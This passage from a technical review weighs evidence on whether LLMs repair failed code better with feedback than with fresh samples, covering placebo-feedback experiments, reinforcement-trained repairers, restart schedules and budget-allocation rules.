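Rewording by rules beat self-repair in every row, even though the rules did not depend on how the program had failed. The advantage was proportionally smaller for Haiku, the strongest of the three models, which solved 26 failed LiveCodeBench tasks with the rules and 20 with self-repair.

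In the paper's worked example, the original description was unambiguous but harder for the model to read than the rewritten one, so the example doesn't quite support the conclusion that many failures come from bad descriptions. The task is to add up all the numbers that can be read off as consecutive digits of a long string, and the original states this in precise mathematical notation. Applying the rules put the sum into words and tidied the symbols, after which Codestral's program passed.

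A more serious difficulty is that all the models ran at a temperature of zero, where the same description produces the same program every time. Any rewording, helpful or not, therefore gave the model another chance to write a correct program, much as a fresh sample would, while self-repair had it work from its old code. Akli and colleagues did not compare their method with fresh samples at a higher temperature, or with a placebo rewording that changes the text without making it clearer. Without these comparisons, the figures for rewording are best read as an upper limit on how many of these failures clearer wording would fix.

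## Does the repairing model use what the feedback says?

The bottleneck claim depends on better explanations producing better repairs because the repairing model uses their content. But feedback always comes with another attempt, and that attempt might account for all of the improvement, in which case any text would work as well. Or the model might be unable to act on a correct diagnosis, in which case a better critic would help little. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on small or older models.

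### Feedback meant for another program

A simple test is to give the repairing model feedback that someone wrote about a different program. If repairs succeed just as often, the content of the feedback did not matter. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues ran this test on CodeGen-Mono, an open 6.1-billion-parameter model from 2022, in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023).

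The model wrote 30 programs for each MBPP task and failed every time on about 321 of the 974 tasks. For these tasks, paid annotators chose a faulty program that looked fairly easy to fix, then wrote what was wrong with it and how to correct it. The researchers kept only feedback they had checked and found correct. One program should have added the three lowest positive numbers in a list but added the three lowest numbers of any sign. The annotator wrote that it "needs to disregard negatives and 0".

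With the right feedback, CodeGen-Mono's repairs had a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@10 of 13.8%. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the programs, these fell to 0.4% and 4.0%. The content clearly mattered, but unrelated feedback may also do damage, for example if the model tries to "disregard negatives" in a program for sorting words. The experiment had no condition without feedback, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing good advice and how much from following bad advice.

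Even with useless advice, the model solved a few tasks (the 4.0%) that it had previously failed 30 times. Further attempts alone could therefore explain up to about three tenths of the success with real feedback.

Chen and colleagues also compared 50 samples of the annotators' feedback with 50 from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time. The annotators addressed 1.8 bugs per program on average, and InstructGPT addressed 1.1. Every program was wrong, but InstructGPT found nothing to correct in 14% of its samples, and another 8% were unrelated to the program. The annotators' samples had neither problem, though the researchers had already removed incorrect feedback from that set.

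Given one attempt per task, CodeGen-Mono solved 36% of test tasks after training on repairs that followed the annotators' feedback. It solved 19% or 25% after training on InstructGPT's repairs, depending on how many examples InstructGPT was given. But InstructGPT wrote both its repairs and the feedback behind them, so the feedback may not explain the difference. InstructGPT also often wrote a correct repair after incorrect feedback, so a correct repair doesn't prove that the feedback helped.

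### A placebo for feedback

*Placebo feedback* has the form of feedback but contains no information about the fault, so it avoids the misleading advice that shuffling introduces. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, June 2026) used it to test three very small models: Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion.

The tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which extends MBPP in the same way. İşcan selected 290 cases in which one of the models had written eight programs for a task and none had passed the visible tests. More than one model had failed on some tasks, so the 290 cases cover 202 different tasks. In every condition the model wrote four more programs per case, and a case counted as solved if at least one passed both the visible tests and a hidden set.

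The conditions differed in what the prompt included besides the task. The "facts" were up to six visible tests that the program had failed, written as inputs and outputs. For the Sunday program, a fact would be that SUN must give 7. The placebo had the same number of bullet points in the same layout, but each was a general statement about requirements, such as "the program should handle every valid input" (an invented example). Whenever the prompt included the failed program, it ended with "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution."

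| What the model read besides the task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh samples) | 26 |
| Failed program and facts | 26 |
| Facts only | 15 |
| Failed program and placebo | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

Every case went through every condition, so İşcan could compare the conditions case by case. Only cases that one condition solved and the other did not, called *discordant pairs*, show a difference between two conditions. Fresh samples solved 25 cases that the failed program alone did not, and the failed program alone solved 7 that fresh samples did not, a net difference of 18. If the two conditions were equally good, each of those 32 cases would be like a coin toss, and 25 or more heads in 32 tosses come up about once in a thousand tries.

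| Comparison (A against B) | Only A solved | Only B solved | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples against failed program only | 25 | 7 | +18 |
| Program and facts against failed program only | 21 | 3 | +18 |
| Program and facts against program and placebo | 22 | 7 | +15 |
| Program and placebo against failed program only | 11 | 8 | +3 |
| Program and facts against fresh samples | 20 | 20 | 0 |

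The first three differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The placebo did slightly better than the failed program alone, but chance could easily explain that difference.

Comparing the facts and placebo conditions is the best test of whether feedback does more than prompt the model to try again. In both conditions, the model saw a failed program and the same instruction and had four attempts. The prompts were also almost the same average length (1,483 and 1,476 characters). The models solved 26 cases with the facts and 11 with the placebo, so the content of the feedback helped in this sample.

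Showing a model its failed program cut the number of solved cases from 26 to 8. Adding facts from the feedback only made up this loss, so these repairs did no better than starting again, which is the break-even point for a loop without a critic.

İşcan then added a condition to find the cause of the harm. The models received the task and the instruction to write a corrected solution, but no failed program. They solved 23 cases, which is not distinguishable from the 26 for plain fresh samples, so the instruction doesn't explain the harm. İşcan suggests that the models stay too close to a wrong program once they have seen it, but this experiment can't rule out the effect of the longer prompt needed to include that program.

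The models also did worse with the facts alone than with no feedback. They solved 12 cases that fresh samples missed, but missed 23 that fresh samples solved. Examples of correct behaviour should make a task easier, so perhaps models this small lose track of the task when the prompt contains much else.

### What the tie does and does not mean

Fresh samples and the program with facts solved the same number of cases, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial advantage for either method. İşcan's 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points, or about 13 cases in either direction, which is half the number each method solved.

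The two methods also solved mostly different cases, with only six in common. With four attempts at very hard tasks, which cases a method solves depends largely on luck. Fresh samples with and without the retry instruction, which are nearly the same method, had only eight solved cases in common. The small overlap is therefore weak evidence that each method suits a different kind of task or that a loop should combine them.

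The advantage of facts over the placebo is less certain than the main result suggests. It reversed in a second sample of 60 other cases, where the model solved one case only with the facts and three only with the placebo. Four discordant pairs are weak evidence, but if the true ratio were the main sample's 22 to 7, a result at least this unfavourable to the facts would occur only about one time in twenty.

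A later follow-up is more troubling because it was larger and should have favoured the facts. İşcan ran new attempts on 69 cases in which the best failed program had passed at least a third of the visible tests. In the original data, the program with facts had beaten fresh samples by 10 cases in this group. In the new run, it beat fresh samples by 6 cases, which could be chance, and the placebo by only 1. A richer version with exceptions and the program's actual outputs also beat its own placebo by only 1 case.

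İşcan fixed the main analysis in advance, but these follow-ups were not preregistered. The main run also reused the 290 cases from an earlier experiment that had suggested two of its three hypotheses, so it confirmed those two with new programs but not new tasks. The evidence that the content of feedback helps models this small is real but fragile.

### Random feedback for a trained repairer

A model might ignore test output because it hasn't been trained to use it. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. For each CodeContests problem, the model wrote a program and, if it failed the visible tests, read their output and tried again, writing at most three programs. The main reward depended on whether the last program passed all the tests, including hidden ones, so using the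 test output well could increase the model's reward.

The table shows the share of CodeContests test problems that each model solved with three programs, either independent or in a repair loop.

| Model | Three fresh samples | One program and up to two repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
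| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, repair worked about as well as starting again. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 25.3% with fresh samples and 24.3% with repair. The untrained Llama models often returned the same program despite feedback on its errors. After training, they made larger changes and repaired all kinds of errors more often.

Larger changes could succeed even if the model doesn't use the feedback, because they produce more varied programs. To check this, Gehring and colleagues replaced the real test output with output from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. They still stopped the loop when a program passed the visible tests.

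With random feedback, the trained models repaired far fewer errors. Their pass@1 fell, and the gap with real feedback widened as they got more attempts, as one would expect if real feedback guides each repair. Their pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten separate loops ends in a correct program, fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues conclude that, without useful feedback, the models try a series of different programs and sometimes reach a correct one by luck.

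That is plausible, but pass@10 can hide a difference on tasks of moderate difficulty. Suppose a loop solves a task 50% of the time with real feedback and 30% of the time with random feedback. The chance that at least one of ten loops solves it would then be 99.9% with real feedback and 97.2% with random feedback, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to less than 3. CodeGen-Mono's pass@10 was much more sensitive to shuffled feedback because its tasks were so hard that even ten attempts seldom succeeded.

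Like shuffled advice, random test output can mislead the repairer, which may explain part of the drop. The result is still good evidence that a repairer can learn to use the content of an error message, and that some of a loop's success comes from making varied attempts, regardless of the feedback.

### When the feedback is nearly perfect

If the repairing model is the limit, even excellent feedback should leave many errors uncorrected. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this using GPT-4.1 mini as the critic. The critic was given the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, where one existed, a full worked solution. It then explained which step was wrong or how to reach the answer. It was instructed not to reveal the answer, and software replaced any correct answer in its feedback with the word "masked". After each failure, the repairing model read the new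 feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds.

The nine tasks covered mathematics, general knowledge, multiple-choice exams, graduate-level science, and five-digit multiplication in decimal and base 16, but none involved programming. The models answering the questions were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking.

Better feedback again helped on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. Llama 4 Maverick finished at 73.3% with it, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. Both conditions allowed the same number of rounds, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

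But accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then slowed and levelled off below the ceiling. The ceiling is the accuracy an ideal model would reach by making full use of all the feedback, after allowing for faulty feedback. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below it on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its gap is roughly five to seven problems.

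On the multiplication tasks, the gap depended heavily on what the model could already do. In ordinary notation, both versions of Claude got nearly every answer right after feedback. In base 16, no model scored above 20%, although the feedback included the intermediate products and left out only the final sum.

To find out why errors remained, Jiang and colleagues then used OpenAI's o4-mini to sort the questions that Claude still got wrong on four of the tests. Two people checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 96% of them. Depending on the test and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of the remaining errors to "feedback resistance", meaning the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to incorporate it. It attributed most of the rest to faulty feedback.

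A model can accept a correction and still be unable to carry it out, as probably happened in base 16, so the term "resistance" can mislead by suggesting stubbornness. One of the paper's examples is also doubtful. Llama 4 Scout is asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It answers wheat, receives feedback that steers it away from wheat without offering any new fact, and answers wheat again. Historians commonly trace the Green Revolution to Norman Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so the model may have been right to keep its answer.

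Jiang and colleagues looked for several possible causes and found no consistent link with any of them:

- Confidence, measured by the average probability that the model gave to each token of its first answer, did not predict how much it improved.
- Familiarity with the subject, estimated from Wikipedia page views, showed no clear pattern.
- Longer calculations did not improve less. Llama 4 Scout gained more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit.
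- The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. On AIME they shared 5 of the 14 problems that at least one of them never solved, and on five-digit multiplication only 1 of 141.

These checks make simple explanations less likely, but most are correlations on a few tasks. Repetition does seem to be part of the problem. On multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to one or two wrong options over many rounds. Raising the temperature barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the ceiling. The untrained Llama models in *RLEF* similarly repeated failed programs.

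The size of the gap would be uncertain for code. A model that doesn't know a historical fact can't work it out from being told its answer is wrong, but a programmer can often work out a fix from the task description and a failing test. The closest evidence from code is the 2023 study with human critics, in which GPT-4 failed to repair some programs no matter who explained the fault.

### How much help do large and small models need?

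*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) includes code and newer models. It uses 500 hard questions from real users, many of them about software or mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer, each with one small error of a different type, such as a reversed comparison or a missing step, for a total of 2,000 faulty answers.

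Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three short, casual replies to each faulty answer, as a user might. One gave the fix ("You put < instead of >"), one described the problem without the fix, and one said only that the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash (the large model) and Qwen3-8B (an open model with 8 billion parameters) then revised the answers. As a baseline, each model also revised them without any reply. The table shows how often the revision fixed the error.

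| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Both models did better with each increase in information. They had one revision in every condition, so extra attempts again can't explain the gains in the later rows. But the two middle rows come from only 400 answers each, so the smaller differences for Gemini are uncertain.

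Qwen and Gemini used the information about equally well when the feedback spelled out the fix. It removed 62% of the errors that Qwen would otherwise have left and 68% of those that Gemini would have left. In percentage points, Qwen's gain was more than three times as large as Gemini's because Qwen had far more errors left to correct.

The models differed more in how well they used a description of the problem. Giving them the actual fix instead of the description added about 15 points for Qwen and 3 for Gemini. Gemini, the larger model, could usually work out the fix from the description, but Qwen often needed to be given it.

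Feedback from real conversations also helped, raising the share of resolved issues across 1,000 examples from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each issue was resolved. Its judgments matched those of human annotators well on the inserted errors but poorly on the real conversations.

How the revisions were judged also mattered. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at 205 inserted errors that Gemini had fixed only with feedback. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to choose between the revisions made with and without feedback, without being told about the error, it picked the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. It tended to favour improvements in style. A study that relies on such preferences could therefore conclude that feedback is useless even when it helps the model fix errors, so it is better to measure repair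 with tests where possible.

The errors were inserted into another model's answers, so this was not strictly self-repair. They were also small changes to good answers, which makes them easier to fix than a program built on the wrong idea.

### Which limit matters for which repairer?

These results suggest a way to separate errors caused by missing information in the feedback from those caused by a weak repairer. The first kind disappear when the same repairer gets better feedback, while the second remain after someone has spelled out the fix. By this measure, missing information accounts for 9.3 percentage points of Gemini's errors and the repairer for 4.4. Both figures are higher for Qwen, the smaller model, at 31.6 and 19.2, but missing information accounts for more errors than the repairer does in both models.

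The weakest repairers are limited mainly by their own ability on tasks they have already failed many times. İşcan's models did no better when given the exact failing tests than when they started over. CodeGen-Mono solved only 13.8% of its failed tasks with ten repairs, even though people had written and checked the feedback. Some weak models in ConvCodeWorld did worse with a good critique and test output than with the critique alone.

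Part of this weakness comes from a lack of practice in following feedback. Chen and colleagues trained a copy of CodeGen-Mono on feedback and repairs for just 44 tasks. On 128 other tasks that the original model had always failed, the trained copy's repairs had a pass@1 of 19% and a pass@10 of 47%. They did not repeat the shuffling test on this copy, so some of the gain may come from general practice on MBPP problems. The copy also succeeded less often when the feedback named more bugs, either because it could not handle several corrections at once or because those programs were further from correct.

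Model size alone doesn't determine which limit matters. The DeepSeek-Coder model in ConvCodeWorld is only slightly larger than CodeGen-Mono, yet reference-informed critiques more than doubled the share of tasks it solved. The two results aren't directly comparable, because ConvCodeWorld's tasks weren't selected for repeated failure and the model had up to ten rounds.

Capable models need less help on ordinary errors. Gemini fixed 86% of the inserted errors with no feedback, so a perfect critic could add at most 14 percentage points. On very hard problems, the repairer's own ability again becomes the limit, as it did for Claude on AIME and perhaps for GPT-3.5 on competition programming. Better feedback therefore helps most when the repairer can write the corrected code but cannot find the fault by itself.

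## When is a fresh attempt better than another repair?

After a program fails, the next attempt can be a repair or a fresh sample. The break-even rule derived earlier gives how much more often a repair must succeed than a fresh sample to make up for the compute its critique uses, but applying it requires knowing both success rates. Several studies have compared repair with fresh sampling at equal budgets, with conflicting results.

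### The 2023 budget experiment

Olausson and colleagues varied the number of first programs from 1 to 25 and the number of repairs per program from 1 to 10. They divided the pass rate of each combination by the pass rate of the same number of fresh samples. A result of 1.05 means repair solved 5% more tasks, for example 63% instead of 60%.

On APPS, GPT-4 with ten first programs and one repair of each reached 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh samples. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, it reached only 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh samples. The second plan did worse than fresh sampling, although it allowed two more programs than the first.

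The table shows the largest gain for each model. These are the best results from many combinations, so the typical gain was smaller.

| Model | Tasks | Largest gain over fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | APPS | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | APPS | Marginal |
| Code Llama | HumanEval | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | HumanEval | 3% |

Both GPT models gained more from repair on harder APPS problems. GPT-3.5's gain reached 34% on competition problems, but its pass rate there was low, so this amounted to only a few more tasks. Code Llama gained less as problems got harder. Difficulty doesn't fully explain these differences, because GPT-3.5 solved introductory APPS problems about as often as HumanEval problems, yet repair helped it only on HumanEval.

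The clearest pattern was that generating more initial programs consistently improved repair's results relative to fresh sampling, while generating more repairs per program often did not improve them enough to justify the extra budget. Olausson and colleagues explain that a larger set of initial programs is more likely to include one that is close to correct.

The counts from their human study, described earlier, show how much the starting program can matter. GPT-4 made 50 repairs of each program using its own explanations. On 6 of the 20 tasks, all 50 repairs of one of the two programs failed, while at least one repair of the other passed. On one of these tasks, 36 repairs of the other program passed.

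Suppose that half of a model's first programs are beyond repair and that each repair of the others has a 40% chance of passing. Ten programs with one repair each give an 89% chance that at least one repair passes. Two programs with ten repairs each give only a 75% chance, despite twice as many repairs, because there is a one-in-four chance that both programs are beyond repair.

### Restarting a stalled loop

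Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to calculate when a loop should give up on a program and start again. They gave 18 models one first program and up to five repairs on each HumanEval problem, then fitted a curve to the results:

> E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt *t*, and E₀ is the share of problems that the first program solves. The decay rate, λ, sets how quickly later attempts lose effectiveness. Codestral's rate was 0.34, so each attempt was about 71% as effective as the one before, compared with 26% for GPT-3.5, whose rate was 1.33.

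To find the restart point, Adnan and Kuhn choose the loss of effectiveness they will accept, θ percent, and solve for the number of attempts, rounding up:

> t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

Llama 3.1 8B has a decay rate of 1.11, so it loses half its effectiveness after 0.62 attempts and 80% after 1.44. Rounded up, these give restart points of 1 and 2 attempts, compared with 3 and 5 for Codestral.

The curve fitted 14 of the models well and three poorly, including a version of GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything in about two attempts, which left too few points to fit.

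Adnan and Kuhn then tested restarts on nine models. At the restart point, they cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original task. Each model still had six attempts in total.

| Model | λ | No restart | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.11 | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 0.97 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.95 | 82.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
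| CodeGemma 7B | 0.93 | 66.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.77 | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Devstral 24B | 0.64 | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.53 | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.46 | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Codestral 22B | 0.34 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |

Restarting helped in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and in the other two the model solved one fewer problem. The five models that had scored below 85% gained 4 to 10 points from the earlier restart. The other four had less room to improve and gained at most 3 points from either restart. Restarts also saved tokens in some cases, such as DeepSeek-Coder-V2, whose total fell from about 108,000 to 89,000.

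This is good evidence that six attempts on one program are too many for a weaker model. It doesn't show that the formula finds the right moment to restart, because Adnan and Kuhn did not try restarting at an arbitrary point. They also did not test six fresh samples, so the repairs between restarts may have added nothing.

The decay curve is weaker evidence than it looks for the loss of "debugging capability" that Adnan and Kuhn infer from it. Fresh samples also solve fewer new problems each time, because the easy ones are solved first. In the earlier example with a Beta distribution, the first fresh sample solved 25% of tasks, the second added 12.5% and the third 7.8%. The halving from the first sample to the second corresponds to a λ of about 0.7, close to many of the fitted values, even though the example involves no debugging.

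### Seven newer models, up to five attempts

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, April 2026) repeated the comparison with models from 2024 and 2025. After each failure, the model received its program and the error message and tried again, up to four times. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Model | HumanEval, first program | After two repairs | After four repairs | MBPP, first program | After four repairs |
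|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 87.2% | 89.6% | 65.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 92.2% |

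The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of each model's total gain. Arimbur's HumanEval counts also imply that, across the seven models, the first repair fixed 34% of failures. The next three fixed 14%, 12% and 4% of the problems still unsolved at the start of each round.

Some of this improvement had little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, but its long reasoning sometimes prevented Arimbur's software from extracting the code from its first reply. A second reply can fix that problem even if the program was already correct. Qwen3 had the same problem when Arimbur turned on its reasoning mode, and its first-attempt pass rate fell from 87.8% to 75.0%.

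Repair success depended heavily on the type of error. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of name errors, where a program uses a variable or function it never defined. They repaired about 66% of syntax errors but only 45% of wrong outputs. A name error's message gives the missing name, whereas a wrong output shows only that the logic failed somewhere. On MBPP, whose problems are shorter, models repaired about 63% of wrong outputs.

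Arimbur also tested whether models repair better if they reason about the cause first. The table shows the percentage-point gain from two repairs on HumanEval under three instructions.

| Model | Just fix it | Explain the bug, then fix it | Reason through error, cause and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 11.0 | 12.2 |

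More reasoning helped every model, and it helped the two larger ones most. That fits the idea that diagnosis limits repair, since the error message was the same in each column. The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain, however, because Llama 3.3 70B's first programs scored from 81.1% to 84.1% across the three runs, even though the prompt was identical and the temperature was zero.

Arimbur then compared four of the models' repair loops, using the shortest instruction, with five fresh samples per problem.

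| Model | Repair | Five fresh samples | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Fresh sampling did better than repair for the smallest model, while repair did as well or better for the others. Arimbur concludes that error messages become more valuable than variety as models improve. But the margins are small: with Llama 3.3 70B, repair's advantage is four problems out of 164. When models solve about 90% of a benchmark, few problems remain to separate the methods. The models may also have seen these well-known problems in training.

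The two methods also used different temperatures, zero for repair and 0.8 for fresh sampling. A fair test would have run the repairs at 0.8 too. Arimbur acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the value of the error message from the effect of temperature.

The apparent saving in tokens is probably misleading. Arimbur attributes it to repair generating only a corrected function, but on these benchmarks a fresh sample is also just one function. More likely, repair used fewer tokens because its loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the fresh-sample totals cover five samples for every problem. Qwen3 used 223,000 tokens for 820 fresh samples, or about 272 each, and its repair loop made 225 attempts. If fresh sampling had also stopped at the first correct program and needed a similar number of attempts, it would have used about 61,000 tokens, well below the 102,000 for repair.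 By the same calculation, fresh sampling would also have used fewer tokens than repair for the other three models.

### Deciding after each failure

The plans so far fix the number of repairs in advance. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces *REx*, a method that instead chooses after every failure whether to repair a promising program, try a neglected one or start again. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to choose between options of uncertain value. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each option's value from a probability distribution and picks the option with the highest estimate, so it still occasionally tries options with poor records.

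REx works as follows:

1. The list of programs begins with an empty program. "Repairing" it means writing a fresh sample.
2. For each program, REx draws a number from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + C × h and 1 + C × (1 − h) + N. Here *h* is the share of tests the program passes and *N* is the number of failed repairs it has had. The constant *C* sets how much weight the tests get, and 20 worked well. For the empty program the parameters are simply 1 and 1 + N.
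3. The model repairs the program with the highest draw.
4. If the new program passes every test, the search ends. Otherwise REx adds it to the list, adds 1 to *N* for the program it came from, and returns to step 2.

Suppose that two fresh samples have produced program A, which passes 80% of the tests, and program B, which passes 40%. Three repairs of A have failed. Leaving aside the programs that those repairs produced, the next choice looks like this:

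| Option | Beta parameters | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 17 and 8 | 0.68 |
| Repair B | 9 and 13 | 0.41 |
| Write a fresh sample | 1 and 3 | 0.25 |

REx will usually repair A, because the draw for a fresh sample beats A's draw only about 4% of the time. If 20 more repairs of A fail, A's parameters become 17 and 28 and its mean falls to 0.38, below B's. The draw for a fresh sample then beats A's 25% of the time. These means are useful only for ranking the options and greatly overestimate real repair rates.

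Using GPT-4, REx needed roughly half as many model calls as the best alternatives on competition-level APPS problems, and between a half and a fifth as many on 38 software-verification problems. It saved no calls on introductory APPS problems, and by the end of the budget of up to 300 calls it had solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives. These were mainly other schedules for repair, so the result is better evidence that flexibility helps than that repair beats fresh sampling.

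Tang and colleagues also qualify the 2023 advice about first programs. On APPS, a fixed plan that began with 25 programs did better than plans that began with 50 or 100. Olausson and colleagues tested no more than 25, so the two results are compatible. Additional first programs help up to a point, after which they leave too little of the budget for repairs.

The share of tests passed is a crude guide to how close a program is to being fixed, because a program that fails half its tests may have one mistake or several unrelated ones. Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, trained a small model to predict how many more repairs a program would need, based on the test output, the diagnosis and the proposed edit. Choosing edits this way took an average of 11.5 repairs to reach a correct program, compared with 14.6 for the best rule that did not use the text and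 16.5 for random choice.

Most of that advantage came from the text. Without the diagnosis, test output and proposed edit, the trained model needed 45% more repairs. Feedback therefore helps predict which repairs are likely to work, as well as showing how to make them. The benefit was much smaller in live searches with eleven other repairers, where the method solved 84.8% of problems after 16 repairs, compared with 83.8% for REx. The method also could not make a fresh attempt, because every search began from one given program.

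### Contest problems and reasoning models

Repair looks less effective on harder problems. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis et al., 2024) compared repair with fresh attempts on CodeContests at the same temperature. With each method, the models generated up to three programs and submitted one for grading on hidden tests. They saw only the public tests during repair. The "reasoning" columns show results for prompts that also included instructions to think through the problem or the failed attempt before writing code.

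| Model | Fresh samples | Repair | Fresh samples, with reasoning | Repair, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 23.1% | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3% | 29.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9% | 35.4% | 31.8% | 40.1% |

Simple repair hurt GPT-4o and helped both Llama models slightly. With reasoning, repair was better for all three. This comparison doesn't count the extra tokens used for reasoning, but the fresh samples in the third column also had reasoning prompts, so reasoning alone doesn't explain repair's lead.

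Zheng and colleagues also found that, with a budget of 100 programs and ten submissions, Llama 3.1 70B did best with repair loops of no more than three programs. More detailed feedback made successive programs more alike. For most models, a pass/fail signal or the failed tests worked best, and detailed debugger output did not improve on them. Details about a program's behaviour help the model fix a slip, but they may also keep it working on an algorithm it should abandon.

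*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On 167 LiveCodeBench problems, independent samples consistently beat the same number of successive revisions, even when the model saw the errors from the public tests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the advantage was largest on hard problems.

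Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for why fresh sampling outperformed revision. One was that fresh sampling benefits from choosing the best of several programs. Applying the same selection to the revisions narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another was that long prompts confuse the model, but adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini's accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.2% compared with 62.2% without it.

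The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration. Gemini 2.5 Flash's successive revisions had an average similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.88 for programs it wrote independently. On one problem, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote exactly the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts after repeatedly failing the same test. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that getting stuck on the same answers is a common failure across methods of this kind.

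The models also spent much less time thinking once they could see an earlier solution. Repair therefore used fewer tokens and less computation than fresh attempts, even though the comparison allowed both the same number of programs. Prompting or training the model to think afresh about each failure might recover some of the loss.

In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 and other models on 216 Codeforces problems, giving each method the same budget of up to $2 per problem. Independent attempts solved more problems than one long run in which the model could execute and debug its code, and more than three shorter runs that split the same budget. They also solved more when the methods were matched by number of model calls. Part of the advantage may come from the grading, because a problem counted as solved if the contest judge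 accepted any of the independent programs, which could number in the dozens.

Dong and Shigida derive a rule for such choices. If a method costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget *B* pays for *B*/*c* independent runs, which all fail with probability (1 − *p*) raised to the power *B*/*c*. The best method is therefore the one with the highest value of

> −ln(1 − p) / c

Suppose a $1 debugging run solves a problem 60% of the time and a 10-cent attempt solves it 10% of the time. The rule gives 0.92 for the run and 1.05 for the attempt, and ten attempts, which also cost $1, do solve the problem slightly more often, at 65%. For small probabilities, the rule is almost the same as the earlier break-even rule. It holds for a single problem with a known *p*, not for a benchmark's average.

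### What shifts the balance

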